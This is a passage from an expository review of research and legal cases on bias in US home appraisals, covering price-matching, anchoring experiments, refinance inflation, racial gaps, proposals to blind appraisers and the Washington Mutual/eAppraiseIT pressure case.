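If appraisers match the price to get future work or keep good relations, they should do it more for people they deal with often. Eriksen and colleagues tested this with about 2.5 million appraisals for which they could identify the lender, the loan officer and the real estate broker. For each appraiser, they compared appraisals involving the lender, loan officer or broker the appraiser dealt with most often with the appraiser's other work.

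| Most frequent partner | Typical share of the appraiser's work | Effect when the plain average is below the price | Effect when it is at least 5% below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender | 45.3% | 2.0 points | 8.4% |
| Loan officer | 4.8% | 1.9 points | 17.8% |
| Real estate broker | 13.6% | 2.4 points | 10.3% |

The third column gives the percentage-point increase in the chance that the appraised value reached the contract price, and the last column gives the relative increase. When the average was less than 1% below the price, familiarity made almost no difference, because appraisers closed such small gaps for nearly everyone.

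The three partners often appear together, because a loan officer works for a lender. When Eriksen and colleagues included all three in the same analysis, the lender's effect shrank to 0.5 points, while the loan officer's was 1.2 and the broker's 1.9. This fits the incentives, since brokers and loan officers depend more directly than lenders on the sale closing.

These effects are small compared with appraisers' general tendency to reach the contract price, and they come from a selective sample. The records identified loan officers and brokers only when the loan had closed and Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought it. In this group, 96.9% of appraisals were at or above the price, so the sample leaves out many cases where an appraiser refused to support the price.

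It is also unclear why familiarity matters. A broker may tell an appraiser about a relevant sale the appraiser would have missed. The appraiser may also have learned which brokers appeal low values.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the longer an appraiser had worked with a lender, the smaller the share of low appraisals. This could be because appraisers become more accommodating over time or because lenders drop those who deliver low values. Among appraisers who had gone the same number of months without delivering a low value, those who then delivered one immediately lost work from the lender. One more appraisal 15% or more above the contract price also reduced the number of assignments from that lender in the next month by 5.6%.

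### Different descriptions of the same house

Appraisers can also reach the contract price by changing the facts that go into the calculation. After a house sells, later appraisals often use it as a comparable sale, so researchers can check one description of the house against another. In *Attribute (Mis)Reporting and Appraisal Bias*, Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu did this for the living area, lot size, bedrooms, bathrooms, condition, design quality and view of 3.5 million homes.

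Only 1.7% of the homes had the same description every time on all seven points. Many of the differences were trivial, and appraisers don't usually go inside the houses they use as comparable sales. But the reported living area of one home in four varied by at least 100 square feet. Even when the same appraiser had valued the house and later used it as a comparable sale, 49% of the homes had at least one inconsistency. On average, the appraiser described the house as larger and in better condition when valuing it than when using it to value another house.

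That difference could reflect different sources of information, such as the appraiser's measurements in one case and tax records in the other. A stricter test was limited to houses that the same appraiser had used as a comparable sale more than once. When the home being valued had a contract price above the automated estimate, the appraiser described the same comparable sale as slightly smaller and as inferior in condition, design and view. Those descriptions justify a larger upward adjustment to its price.

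The average difference in living area was 4 square feet, on homes averaging nearly 2,000. Most appraisers described repeated comparable sales consistently, so the small average may reflect larger changes in a minority of reports. Random mistakes would not depend on whether the appraiser needed a higher value for the next house. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu conclude that at least some appraisers misreport on purpose. This pattern is stronger evidence of intent than the weights, because an appraiser can usually find a sincere reason for those.

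### Loans at a threshold

Low appraisals are rarer at loan-to-value thresholds such as 80%, as Calem and colleagues' cost model predicted. Lenders routinely tell appraisers how much the buyer wants to borrow, so an appraiser can work out whether a loan is at a threshold.

The change from 79% to 80% is the clearest example. At 79%, 10.1% of appraisals were below the contract price, 29.0% matched it exactly and 60.9% were above it. At 80%, 5.2% were below, 30.8% matched exactly and 64.0% were above.

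Buyers bidding less at a threshold can explain little of this, because lower bids would also make automated estimates fall below the price less often. At a ratio of 90%, appraisals were 52% less likely to be below the price than at ratios under 70%, while automated estimates were only 2% less likely.

Differences between appraisers do not explain the pattern either. Among appraisals that did not exceed the price, the share of exact matches rose by about 12 percentage points between ratios of 79% and 80%, after adjustment for local conditions and price. When Calem and colleagues also adjusted for the appraiser's identity, the rise was still about 10 points. However, including the appraiser's identity raised the share of variation their model explained from about 5% to 19%, so some appraisers match the price far more readily than others.

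### What lenders and buyers lose

An appraisal should help a lender recognize a risky loan. Calem and colleagues used about 900,000 loans made between 2003 and 2009 to test whether borrowers defaulted less often when the valuation was high relative to the sale price. They held constant loan size, credit score, income, local price changes and other risks, and counted a loan as in default if the borrower fell at least 120 days behind within three years.

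The automated estimate predicted default better than the appraisal did. When the estimate was 10% higher relative to the price, the default rate was about 0.27 percentage points lower, against an overall rate of 4.5%. When the appraisal was 10% higher, the default rate was only about 0.05 points lower. Appraisals above the price had some predictive value. Among loans with an appraisal at or below the price, the size of the appraisal had no detectable relationship with default, while the automated estimate predicted default better than it did in the whole sample.

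Appraisals may still prevent some defaults. The data covered only completed loans, so they excluded any risky purchase that a low appraisal had stopped. For this reason, Calem and colleagues say they cannot measure how much appraisals contribute overall to preventing defaults.

Two other studies link favorable appraisals to missed payments. Agarwal and colleagues found that early default was 0.13 percentage points more common after an exact match than after a low appraisal, although this result was only weakly significant. An appraisal at the contract price also raised the chance of loan approval by about 2 percentage points for borrowers with low credit scores or high loan-to-value ratios. Eriksen, Kuang and Zhu found that highly leveraged borrowers were 6% to 15% more likely to fall seriously behind if the appraiser had understated a comparable sale. Their comparison allowed for differences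 between lenders, since a careless lender might attract both bad appraisals and bad loans.

For buyers, the main loss is the chance to pay less. Price cuts after a low appraisal averaged 6%, or $18,000 on a $300,000 house, compared with 2% after other appraisals. Some low appraisals coincide with defects that would have lowered the price anyway, so Fout and Yao accounted for the condition of the house, foreclosure and signs of overbidding. They still found that a low appraisal multiplied the odds of a price cut by about 30. In their example, this would raise an 8% chance to about 73%.

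Low appraisals also caused harm, roughly doubling the odds that a sale was delayed or canceled, especially for borrowers with a loan-to-value ratio of exactly 80%. Some were probably mistaken, since they were more common for unusual homes, in areas with few recent sales, and in rising markets, where comparable sales lag behind current prices. But the odds of a low appraisal were about six times as high when Fannie Mae's model put the value below the contract price, so on the whole low appraisals did identify homes for which buyers had agreed to pay too much.

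### Which neighborhoods get low appraisals

The share of low appraisals varies widely by city. In Fout and Yao's data, it was 23% in Las Vegas and 22% in Miami, where house prices had fallen especially sharply, but only 3% in Boston, Denver and Seattle.

Low appraisals are also more common in Black neighborhoods. Grodzicki and colleagues compared census tracts, small areas the Census Bureau uses for statistics. The rate of low appraisals was about 66% higher in a tract where half the residents were Black than in one with no Black residents. Much of this gap reflected other differences, but low appraisals were still 23% more likely after the researchers controlled for the house, the comparable sales, the local market, the neighborhood's income and education, and the individual appraiser.

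Appraisers may know things about a neighborhood that are missing from the data, such as a recent decline in demand. To reduce this problem, Grodzicki and colleagues used each tract's 1970 racial makeup to predict its makeup today, and related only the predicted part to appraisals. Recent changes in a neighborhood could not have affected the 1970 census. With this method, they estimated the increase at 13%, or 1.1 percentage points. They found no significant change in exact matches, but fewer appraisals above the contract price.

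The estimate measures the effect of race only if the 1970 makeup has no other connection with low appraisals today. That is a demanding assumption, because decades of restricted lending and low investment could have left a neighborhood with fewer sales or weaker demand, either of which could lead to low appraisals even if the appraiser ignored race.

The effect largely disappeared when the appraiser had worked in the neighborhood before, or when many appraisals had taken place there recently. Grodzicki and colleagues take this as a sign that appraisers use race as a substitute for information they lack, rather than acting on dislike. Alternatively, lenders may keep sending work in a neighborhood to appraisers who have already supported prices there. Returning appraisers would then be more accommodating, whatever they had learned about the area.

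A higher rate of low appraisals also does not prove that appraisers undervalue homes in Black neighborhoods. The study compares appraisals with the contract price, which may be too high or too low. Appraisers raise so many values to the contract price elsewhere that some of the gap could arise because they are less willing to do so in Black neighborhoods. The low appraisals there might then be more accurate, but buyers and sellers would still face more canceled sales and larger down payments than those elsewhere. To separate undervaluation in one place from inflation in another, researchers need an estimate of each home's value that does not depend on the contract price.

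## The same house valued with and without the contract price

When a borrower defaults and Fannie Mae ends up owning the house, it hires a local appraiser to value it for marketing, before any buyer has agreed to a price. If a buyer later agrees to one and applies for a mortgage, the lender orders another appraisal, and this time the appraiser has the contract. In a 2016 study of confirmation bias, Eriksen and colleagues used these pairs of appraisals to see how knowing the price changes an appraiser's work.

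The study covered 8,533 foreclosed homes that two appraisers valued within six months of each other between 2012 and 2015. Nobody repaired or altered the homes in between. The sample includes homes whether or not the sale closed, so it does not leave out low appraisals that ended a sale.

The earlier appraiser valued the home before it had a contract price, and matched the eventual price exactly in 3.0% of cases. The later appraiser, who knew the price, matched it in 19.2%. The earlier appraisals were at or above the contract price for 44.7% of the homes, and the later ones for 92.7%. If the later appraisers would otherwise have matched the price as rarely as the earlier ones, knowing it produced about five in six of their exact matches.

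On average, the informed value was 5.7% higher than the blind one. Part of the difference came from local prices, which rose by an average of 1.6% in the roughly 82 days between the two appraisals. After adjusting for the price index in each home's ZIP code, Eriksen and colleagues found a gap of 4.2%, or about $12,000 on a house with a blind value of $290,000. The gap fell to 3.1% when they also adjusted for differences in how the two appraisers described the house. The 3.1% estimate may be too low, because describing a house more favorably is one way to justify a higher value.

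### How the two appraisals differed at each step

The blind appraisers used an average of 6.4 comparable sales, and the informed appraisers used 3.8. The table shows how the value implied by those sales compared with the contract price at each stage.

| Stage | Blind: average gap from price | Informed: average gap from price | Blind: share at or above price | Informed: share at or above price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
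| Average of the chosen comparable sales | +8.4% | +7.9% | 68% | 81% |
| Average after adjustments | +2.3% | +5.9% | 54% | 82% |
| Final appraised value | −1.0% | +4.0% | 45% | 93% |

(For the blind appraisals after adjustments, the study's text gives 44% instead of 54%, but only the higher figure fits its other statistics.)

The comparable sales cost more than the appraised homes because many of the foreclosed homes were among the cheapest in their neighborhoods. Informed appraisers did not choose more expensive sales on average than blind appraisers did, but the average price of the sales they chose was within 10% of the contract price for 65% of homes, compared with 48% for blind appraisers. The informed appraisers' average was often just above the contract price.

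Differences in the adjustments account for about four-fifths of the $6,400 gap between the average final values, before any allowance for rising prices. Blind appraisers lowered the price of the average comparable sale by about $7,400, mainly because it was a better house than the foreclosed one. Informed appraisers took off only about $2,400, roughly $5,000 less.

Informed appraisers also rated the homes' condition 0.3 points better on a six-point scale, but most of the disagreement about the homes was unrelated to bias. The two appraisers agreed on condition only 56% of the time and on quality only 60% of the time, and they often disagreed in both directions. Their living-area figures differed by more than 1% for 59% of the homes. Eriksen and colleagues suspect that appraisers find the rating categories confusing.

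Reconciliation added little to the average gap, but it was the step where informed appraisers aimed for the contract price. When the plain average of their adjusted sales was below that price, nearly all of them gave a final value above the average, but they rarely did so when the average was at or above the price. Blind appraisers, who had never seen the price, became gradually less likely to go above the average as it rose relative to the price, with no jump where the two were equal.

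### Whether the contract price was the cause

The two appraisers also worked for different clients. The blind appraiser was helping a seller decide how to market a house, so there was no pending sale to endanger. The informed appraiser worked for a lender with a customer waiting. Some of the 4.2% gap could therefore come from the difference in client and purpose. The seller's assignment may have required more comparable sales.

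The way homes entered the sample could also have widened the gap. If Fannie Mae based its asking prices on the blind values, homes the blind appraiser had overvalued would have sold more slowly, and some would have missed the six-month limit. The sample would then include too many undervalued homes, and the second appraisal would tend to be higher even if neither appraiser was biased.

However, neither explanation accounts for the jump at the contract price. An appraiser who favored lenders but did not know the price would raise values in general and have no reason to stop at that figure. So the 4.2% estimate is less secure than the conclusion that appraisers use the contract price as a target.

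The averages also suggest that anchoring or honest updating is not the full explanation. Blind values averaged 1.0% below the contract price, or about 0.6% above it after adjusting for the rise in the market. If informed appraisers had started with similar estimates and moved them toward the price, their values would have averaged no more than 0.6% above it, but they averaged 4.0% above. Appraisers could raise the average this way by increasing low estimates and leaving high ones alone, although informed appraisers could also have started with higher estimates because the client had changed.

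The foreclosed homes in the sample were also smaller than other homes and sold for about half as much. To check whether the pattern was limited to foreclosed homes, Eriksen and colleagues examined 3.75 million ordinary purchase appraisals. Of these, 92.4% were at or above the contract price, almost the same share as for the foreclosed homes, and the same jump appeared in the weighting. So appraisers who know the price treat the two kinds of home alike. The comparison cannot show how appraisers who didn't know the price would have valued ordinary homes, because nobody had appraised those homes without a contract. House prices were also fairly stable in these years, and the gap could be larger in a more volatile market.

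### Experiments in which the researcher chose the number

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change the price and keep everything else the same. In 1987, Northcraft and Neale had real estate agents and students tour a house and estimate its value. Those who saw a higher list price gave higher estimates. According to Freybote's review in *Market Feedback and Valuation Judgment* (2012), the list price also influenced what participants considered a reasonable purchase price and the lowest offer they would accept. List prices far from the house's true value had as much influence as plausible ones.

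A later experiment, *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found an anchoring index of 67% among real estate agents. The index is the change in the average estimate divided by the change in list price, so raising the list price by $30,000 would raise the average estimate by about $20,000.

Unlike real estate agents, appraisers have to justify a value with comparable sales, but knowing the price can affect which sales they pick. *Price-knowledge-induced bias* (Gallimore and Wolverton, 1997) reports an experiment with appraisers in the United States and the United Kingdom. In both countries, knowing the pending price could lead appraisers to choose comparable sales that were not the best matches and could bias the final value. In an earlier experiment, Wolverton found that the sale price biased the choice of comparable sales but the list price did not.

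Anchoring may not be the only reason for this. In Gallimore and Wolverton (1999), *The Influence of Clients on the Behaviour of Appraisers and Valuers*, 39% of US appraisers agreed that their role in mortgage work was to validate the pending sale price.

Other numbers have had mixed effects. Freybote describes several experiments with commercial appraisers:

- In a market they did not know, appraisers moved their values toward an anonymous expert's opinion. In a familiar market, any such effect was too weak to distinguish from chance.
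- When appraisers updated their own earlier valuation of an apartment building, they changed it too little in response to new information.
- A property's assessed value had no detectable influence on them.
- Appraisers with access to a commercial property database did not anchor on another expert's opinion, while those without it did to some extent. But the average values of the two groups did not differ significantly, so it is doubtful that the database helped.

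A number may therefore have more influence when the appraiser has little other information or thinks it is relevant to the home's value. A contract price is always relevant, even to an appraiser who knows the neighborhood well.

Appraisers may also carry a bias from one job to the next. Hansz and Diaz (2001), in *Valuation Bias in Commercial Appraisal*, told some appraisers that a property they had just valued had sold for more than their estimate. These appraisers gave a higher value to the next, unrelated property than a group that received no feedback did. Appraisers told that their estimate had been too high did not lower the next one significantly. One possible reason for the difference is that clients have taught appraisers to expect more trouble over low values than over high ones.

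Freybote repeated this experiment after the housing crash with 40 certified residential appraisers from the Portland, Oregon, area. They valued a vacant lot in Georgia, and some then received a note giving a sale price 15% above or below their estimate. All 40 next valued a different lot. Neither kind of note had a significant effect on the second valuation. With only ten appraisers in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The result may also reflect the depressed market, or it may have arisen because these appraisers mostly worked through appraisal management companies and had little direct contact with lenders.

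### Refinance appraisals and other targets

When homeowners refinance, they replace their mortgage with a new one. Nobody is buying the house, so the appraiser has no contract price to match. If the contract price were the only source of bias, these appraisals would be accurate on average.

Agarwal, Ben-David and Yao (2013), in *Collateral Valuation and Borrower Financial Constraints*, tested this with more than a million pairs of transactions on the same homes, starting with mortgages made between 1990 and 2011. In some pairs the owner refinanced the house and later sold it, and in the others the house sold twice. Suppose houses that sold twice, five years apart, gained 20% on average, but similar houses refinanced at the start of those five years sold at the end for only 14% more than their appraised values. The refinance appraisals were then probably about 5% too high.

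With controls for the local market, the house and the loan, the estimated bias was 4.6% for refinances that changed the interest rate or loan term, and 6.8% for cash-out refinances, in which the owner borrows more than the old debt and keeps the difference. The estimated average bias depends on the method, and rose from 3.6% in the 2012 draft to above 5% in the version published in 2015.

This method treats the later sale price as the true value, so it would overstate the bias if owners who refinanced maintained their homes less well than others. Agarwal and colleagues controlled for sales after a default, and further tests of the sample and of changes in the homes left the results largely unchanged. Even without pressure, appraisers can also overvalue homes in a falling market because their comparable sales date from when prices were higher. This may be why the estimates for 2007 to 2011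 reached 7.5% for ordinary refinances and 9.3% for cash-outs.

Without a contract price, the appraiser can aim for the value the loan requires. An owner who wants to borrow $240,000 at a loan-to-value ratio of 80% needs an appraisal of $300,000. Interest rates rose at ratios of 85%, 90% and 95%, and appraisals for ordinary refinances at or just below those ratios were more biased than appraisals for those just above. The bias was also 1.7 percentage points larger when a mortgage broker or another third party had arranged the loan.

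The limit on the size of loans that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may buy provides another test. An owner whose loan is close to that limit cannot use a higher appraisal to borrow much more. For cash-out refinances, the bias was 6.9% among loans of up to 85% of the limit and 4.2% among those close to it. For ordinary refinances, the corresponding figures were 4.8% and 0.6%. If outdated comparable sales were the main cause, we would not expect the bias to be much smaller near the limit. But owners with larger loans also tend to have more expensive houses, which may be easier or harder to value.

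An owner can also tell the appraiser what value they need. Diaz and Hansz (2010), in *A Taxonomic Field Investigation into Induced Bias in Residential Real Estate Appraisals*, tested this with one house in Arlington, Texas. Between October 2003 and March 2004, the homeowner hired three pairs of appraisers. The two in each pair visited on consecutive days without knowing about each other. The homeowner told one that the value had to be at least $150,000 for a home-equity loan, and told the other only that the valuation would help with a decision.

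| Date | No figure mentioned | Told that the owner needed $150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2003 | $128,000 | $156,000 |
| December 2003 | $124,000 | $150,000 |
| March 2004 | $137,000 | $150,000 |

A statistical model based on 321 local sales valued the house at about $126,500. The owner's figure was almost 20% higher, too far above the model's estimate to reach just by reweighting the same sales. The appraisers who knew that figure reached it largely by choosing more expensive comparable sales, averaging about $155,000, compared with $127,000 for the other appraisers.

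Diaz and Hansz report that reviewers rejected the study in 2004 and 2005 because the sample was too small. They reply that a biologist who finds wolf hair in a valley doesn't need thirty more samples to know wolves live there. That reasonably defends the claim that some appraisers give owners the value they ask for, but the experiment can't show how many do. Even if the request had made no difference, the three appraisers who heard it would have given the three highest values one time in twenty. The owner also gave them both a number and a reason to reach it, so the experiment doesn't separate anchoring from a wish to please the client.

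Lenders are not allowed to tell appraisers what value the owner hopes for, but Krivorotov and Lacour-Little (2020), in *AVM versus Appraisal-Based Underwriting in Refinance Mortgages*, found signs that some appraisers learn it anyway. They studied about two million applications from 2013 to 2017 for refinances that took out little or no cash. In each application, the borrower and loan officer first estimated the home's value. The later appraisal matched their estimate exactly in about 7.5% of cases and equaled or exceeded it in about 60%.

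Krivorotov and Lacour-Little used simulations to rule out coincidence and rounding. The match rate stayed about the same when they left out homes with a recent sale price that both estimates could have copied. But they compared the first estimate with the last appraisal, so some matches may have followed an appeal or a second appraisal. The owner could also have mentioned a figure during the appraiser's visit, without the lender's involvement.

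Exact matches were more common when the owner's estimate was higher than an automated valuation, and when the loan was large relative to the home's value. They were also concentrated among certain appraisers, and about 15% of those with at least ten appraisals never matched the owner's figure. But the appraisers who matched it most often did not have more work, and loans with a match were, if anything, less likely to be approved or to close. These last two findings give less support to the idea that appraisers match the figure to please lenders.

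Exact matches are much more common in home purchases than in refinances, but the ban on sharing the owner's estimate may explain only part of the difference. A negotiated price is better evidence of value than an owner's guess. A low appraisal also does less damage to a refinance, because the owner can often borrow less. Krivorotov and Lacour-Little found that many borrowers changed the loan amount after the appraisal and ended up at a loan-to-value threshold again.

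### The case for and against blinding appraisers

Blinding means keeping the client's number from an evaluator until the verdict is final. Eriksen and colleagues propose it for home appraisals. They argue that appraisers who don't see the contract price and aren't allowed to use it have no number to confirm. The lender would then have two separate pieces of evidence, the price and the appraisal, and a low appraisal could warn it that the buyer had agreed to pay too much.

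They also suggest requiring appraisers to give high and low comparable sales balanced weights. This would make it harder to hit the contract price exactly, but in their data equal weights would have raised the average appraisal, because informed appraisers' plain averages of the comparable sales were already 5.9% above the contract price, higher than their final values. Blinding appraisers to the contract price would affect how they choose and adjust comparable sales, as well as how they weight them.

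The main argument against hiding the contract price from appraisers is that the price is useful evidence. 61% of blind values were within 10% of the contract price, compared with 84% of informed ones. Some of that difference is bias, but some may come from information that the buyer and seller had and the blind appraiser lacked.

Blinding would also cause trouble if lenders still had to use the lower of the contract price and the appraised value. More than half of the blind values were below the contract price, compared with about 7% of the informed ones. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the value used for the loan would average about 5% less than the contract price, or about $15,000 less on a $300,000 purchase. Many buyers would have to find more cash or renegotiate because of ordinary errors in the appraisal. The problem would probably be smaller for ordinary homes, which are easier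 to value than foreclosed ones.

A lender could avoid much of this by itself combining the contract price with the appraiser's independent opinion of value, giving more weight to the more reliable figure. It could also deduct any seller concessions from the price, so the appraiser would not need the contract to learn about them.

Keeping the price secret would be hard, however. An appraiser who learns that the buyer wants to borrow $240,000 can guess that this is 80% of $300,000. The list price is often public, and an agent or loan officer could still call the appraiser. Effective blinding would have to cover the loan amount and conversations about the deal as well as the contract.

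Some causes of high appraisals would remain even if nobody leaked the contract price to the appraiser. Mayer and Nothaft (2022), in *Appraisal overvaluation*, found that the comparable sales appraisers use are generally worth more than the home they are valuing. The appraisal will be too high unless the appraiser deducts enough for the differences. An appraiser who loses work after low appraisals could also respond to blinding by raising every estimate a little. Lenders would still overestimate the value of their collateral, although they could correct for a steady upward bias.

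## What surveys and legal cases say about pressure on appraisers

Appraisal databases contain values and comparable sales but not the phone calls and emails between clients and appraisers, so direct evidence that clients asked for higher values comes from lawsuits, surveys and testimony. Most of this evidence is about the housing boom of the 2000s.

### Washington Mutual and eAppraiseIT

The best-documented case concerns Washington Mutual, then the country's largest savings and loan, a type of bank that specializes in mortgages. In 2007 Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, sued the appraisal management company eAppraiseIT and its parent, First American Corporation. He accused them of colluding with Washington Mutual to inflate home values (New York Attorney General, *NY Attorney General Sues First American And Its Subsidiary*, 2007). Federal law kept him from suing Washington Mutual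 itself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit alleges appraisal firm hiked values*.

The complaint drew heavily on internal emails. A judge of the New York Supreme Court, the state's trial court, summarized its allegations in *People v First Am. Corp* (2009). In spring 2006, Washington Mutual hired eAppraiseIT and a competitor, LSI, to manage its appraisals. eAppraiseIT took on about 50 of the lender's former appraisers and allegedly let them override other appraisers' values. The lender could also request a reconsideration of value, asking the appraiser to review a disputed figure. Its loan staff soon complained that values were too low for loans to close. An eAppraiseIT executive wrote that loan officers routinely named the exact value they needed, or asked for several reconsiderations of the same house, without supplying new information.

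Later that year, Washington Mutual indicated that it might give eAppraiseIT more business "if the appraisal issues are resolved". In December, an executive told colleagues that the lender was unhappy because eAppraiseIT's values were lower than its competitor's.

According to the complaint, the lender demanded in February 2007 that its loan staff choose the appraisers for a "proven appraiser" list. An appraiser's place on the list would depend on how often their appraisals came in "on value" without a request for reconsideration. eAppraiseIT told First American that month, "we have agreed to roll over and just do it."

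Executives discussed the legal risk, and one warned in April that the arrangement would look like collusion. eAppraiseIT's president told First American that it broke federal rules against influencing appraisers, but First American allegedly told eAppraiseIT to continue. One appraiser who was dropped from the list wrote that Washington Mutual had spent two weeks pressing for a different value, and had since applied pressure over every appraisal that fell below its predetermined figure.

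Both companies denied wrongdoing. Inman (2007) reported that First American said the attorney general had taken a handful of emails out of context. Washington Mutual said that inflated appraisals were against its interests and that its own six-week investigation had found no systematic effort to inflate them.

### What the courts decided

No court ruled on whether eAppraiseIT had inflated appraisals. The 2009 decision mainly concerned whether federal law prevented New York from suing. New York's highest court also let the case go ahead in 2011 (Stempel, 2011, *New York Court Allows Lawsuit Over Bogus Home Appraisals*).

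The trial began in June 2012. Appraisers testified that their Washington Mutual work stopped after years of satisfactory service. They later learned they had been dropped from the list of appraisers for refusing to supply the values loan officers wanted. In a 2007 email, a former member of the lender's sales staff wrote that someone had "totally scrubbed" the list, removing good appraisers and keeping bad ones. An expert witness for the state said the company's values were generally higher than independent benchmarks. These details come from the New York Attorney General's announcement, *A.G. Schneiderman Secures $7.8 Million Settlement With First American Corporation And Eappraiseit* (2012), which omits any defense response. First American's successor settled that September for $4 million in penalties and $3.8 million in costs.

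The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2014) describes competing evidence on the extent of appraisal inflation in a class action by borrowers. The borrowers' first economist, Dr. French, compared the original appraisals for a sample of 450 loans in five metropolitan areas with new appraisals made as of the same dates. This was a back-check, an independent repeat of an evaluation to measure the first evaluator's error. French concluded that 38.2% of appraisals in those areas were almost certainly inflated and that the nationwide share was at least 14.6%. The five areas accounted for 38% of eAppraiseIT's work for the lender, and 38.2% of 38% is about 14.5%, so the nationwide minimum seems to count no inflated appraisals outside those areas.

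A second economist, Dr. Courchane, found that eAppraiseIT's values were above an automated valuation in 52.9% of cases and below it in 41.9%. In 13.7% of cases the appraisal almost exactly matched the owner's or buyer's own estimate, which Courchane considered highly unlikely to happen by chance. But that rate may not have been unusual for the industry. In the records from 2013 to 2017, exact matches made up about 7.5% of refinance appraisals and 29% of purchase appraisals. At those rates, a lender with three purchases for every seven refinances would have had exact matches in about 14% of its appraisals.

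The company's expert, Dr. James, repeated the comparison with automated valuations and found eAppraiseIT's appraisals less inflated than the rest of the market. James also objected that French had no control group of appraisals for other lenders. The judge was not convinced, reasoning that inflation across the whole market would affect the new appraisals as well as the old ones. That is true of inflated house prices, but if appraisers for most lenders were raising values to reach a contract price, a new appraiser with no stake in the loan would value homes lower than they did. French's comparison could therefore show that eAppraiseIT's values were too high without showing that its deal with Washington Mutual was the cause.

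The judge called the dispute a battle of the experts and left it for trial. The parties settled before trial, for more than $10 million according to the National Association of Realtors. The *Final Judgment and Order of Dismissal* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2015) records that eAppraiseIT still denied the claims and that the settlement was not an admission of liability.

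The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which took over Washington Mutual's affairs after the bank failed, sued eAppraiseIT's successor for at least $129 million and LSI for $154 million in 2011, according to the law firm Orrick. It claimed that inflated appraisals had induced the bank to make loans it would otherwise have refused, whereas New York had described the bank as the source of the inflation. Both accounts could be right, because a high value helped the loan staff, while the bank bore the loss on any loan it kept. The bank sold about two-thirds of the loans in the California case to investors.

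### Surveys of appraisers

A lawsuit about one lender can't show how many appraisers experienced pressure. October Research, which published a newsletter for the trade, asked about this in 2003 and again in a survey released in December 2006. The share reporting pressure rose from 55% to 90%. Harney, in *Appraiser pressure at pandemic proportions*, reports that the second survey covered 1,200 appraisers from every state. They named these sources of pressure:

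| Source of pressure | Share of appraisers |
|---|---|
| Mortgage brokers | 71% |
| Real estate agents | 56% |
| Consumers, usually home sellers | 35% |
| Mortgage lenders | 33% |
| Appraisal management companies | 25% |

Harney also reports that 68% of the appraisers surveyed had lost a client after refusing to raise a value, and 45% had gone unpaid. Alan Hummel, an executive at Forsythe Appraisals, which co-sponsored the survey, thought brokers were the worst offenders because they would be "long gone" by the time a loan failed. Investors could, however, force a lender to buy back a bad loan.

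The survey's margin of error, 2.8 percentage points, covers only the chance error in a random sample of 1,200. It doesn't account for the possibility that appraisers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer. The question was also broad. According to Naked Capitalism's *Real Estate Appraisers Pressured to Give Higher Valuations* (2007), it covered pressure to "restate, adjust or change values", which could include an insistent request to correct a real mistake. The 90% would include appraisers who had one such call in a year as well as those who had one every day.

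The Appraisal Foundation, which oversees the profession's standards, ran a larger survey in 2004. It handed out about 55,000 forms at courses on those standards and got 7,646 back (14%). Among residential appraisers who replied, 55% said clients expected them to hit a particular number, according to a la mode's *Appraisal Foundation survey of thousands of appraisers reveals extent of lender pressure*. The figure for all respondents was 38%, and 62% agreed they had lost work for failing to reach a required value.

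So few appraisers replied that we can learn little from the survey about appraisers as a whole. The true share among all 55,000 could be anywhere from about 5%, if nobody who ignored the form had faced such expectations, to about 91%, if everyone who ignored it had. The survey is much better evidence that thousands of appraisers faced these expectations than that most did.

Surveys are even weaker evidence of how many appraisers gave in. A mortgage trade magazine cited October Research as showing that 51% of appraisers sometimes went along with pressure. a la mode's *Measuring client pressure and its consequences* points out that the 51% were respondents who guessed that at least 40% of their colleagues did so. Hummel said that the vast majority refused, but he had no count either.

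All three surveys predate the 2009 independence rules. They describe a market in which the mortgage broker often chose the appraiser.

### The petition and the crisis inquiry

From 2000 to 2007, a coalition of appraisal organizations circulated a petition complaining to the government, and 11,000 appraisers signed it. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, described the petition in a passage quoted in William K. Black's *The Wall Street Journal Still Refuses to Grasp Accounting Control Fraud* (2014). An earlier count of 8,000 signers was roughly a tenth of the profession, according to a report quoted in *Nonfeasance in Financial Oversight* (2008).

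The petition's signers told the head of the Appraisal Subcommittee, the federal body that monitors state regulation of appraisers, that lenders and real estate agents pressed appraisers "as a normal course of business" to reach or exceed a predetermined value. The signers chose to take part, and the petition did not count incidents, so it cannot show that such pressure was normal. But each signer gave a name and address, which took some courage if lenders were blacklisting appraisers who complained.

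Dennis Black, a Florida appraiser, also gave the commission written evidence in *Testimony of Dennis J. Black* (2010). Students in his classes said clients had ordered them to ignore missing kitchens and damaged walls, and many said they had lost clients by refusing. Black had also reviewed 15 appraisals for Coast Bank of Florida, which failed in 2007. Borrowers there had heard they would pay only 90% of the appraised value and gain instant equity. The price was exactly 90% of the appraisal in nine cases and between 87.5% and 89.8% in the other six.

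The client's number at Coast Bank was therefore above the contract price. A house priced at $270,000 needed an appraisal of $300,000. A search for appraisals that exactly matched the contract price would have found none in these files. However, Black encountered the files as an expert witness in a fraud case, so they don't show how common the practice was.

### How the pressure reaches an appraiser

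The lawsuits, surveys and testimony describe several ways for a client to get a higher value:

- A broker telephones before assigning the work and asks whether the appraiser can reach a certain figure. Hummel called this "dialing for values". An appraiser who says no never gets the job, so no low appraisal appears in any database.
- The client stops sending work after a low value, or refuses to pay for the report.
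- A lender puts the appraiser on a blacklist, or leaves them off a list of approved appraisers.
- The lender asks for a reconsideration of value, sometimes more than once.
- A client asks the appraiser to leave defects out of the report.
- A real estate agent threatens to send buyers elsewhere unless the lender drops the appraiser.

Some of these practices also have legitimate uses, since lenders need a way to exclude incompetent appraisers. The finance blog Calculated Risk (2007) acknowledged that Washington Mutual's list might possibly have been good risk management, although it considered the alleged conduct a red flag. The online lender Amerisave had a list of nearly 12,000 "ineligible" appraisers on its website, according to Inman's *Report lenders blacklisted appraisers* (2009), but the list's length doesn't show why anyone was on it. At Washington Mutual, loan staff allegedly controlled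 the list and judged appraisers by whether their values supported the loan.

A list like this can also raise the share of appraisals that confirm the contract price without any appraiser changing their behavior. If half of a lender's appraisals come from appraisers who confirm the price 95% of the time, and half from appraisers who confirm it 85% of the time, the overall rate is 90%. If the lender keeps only the first group, the rate rises to 95%.

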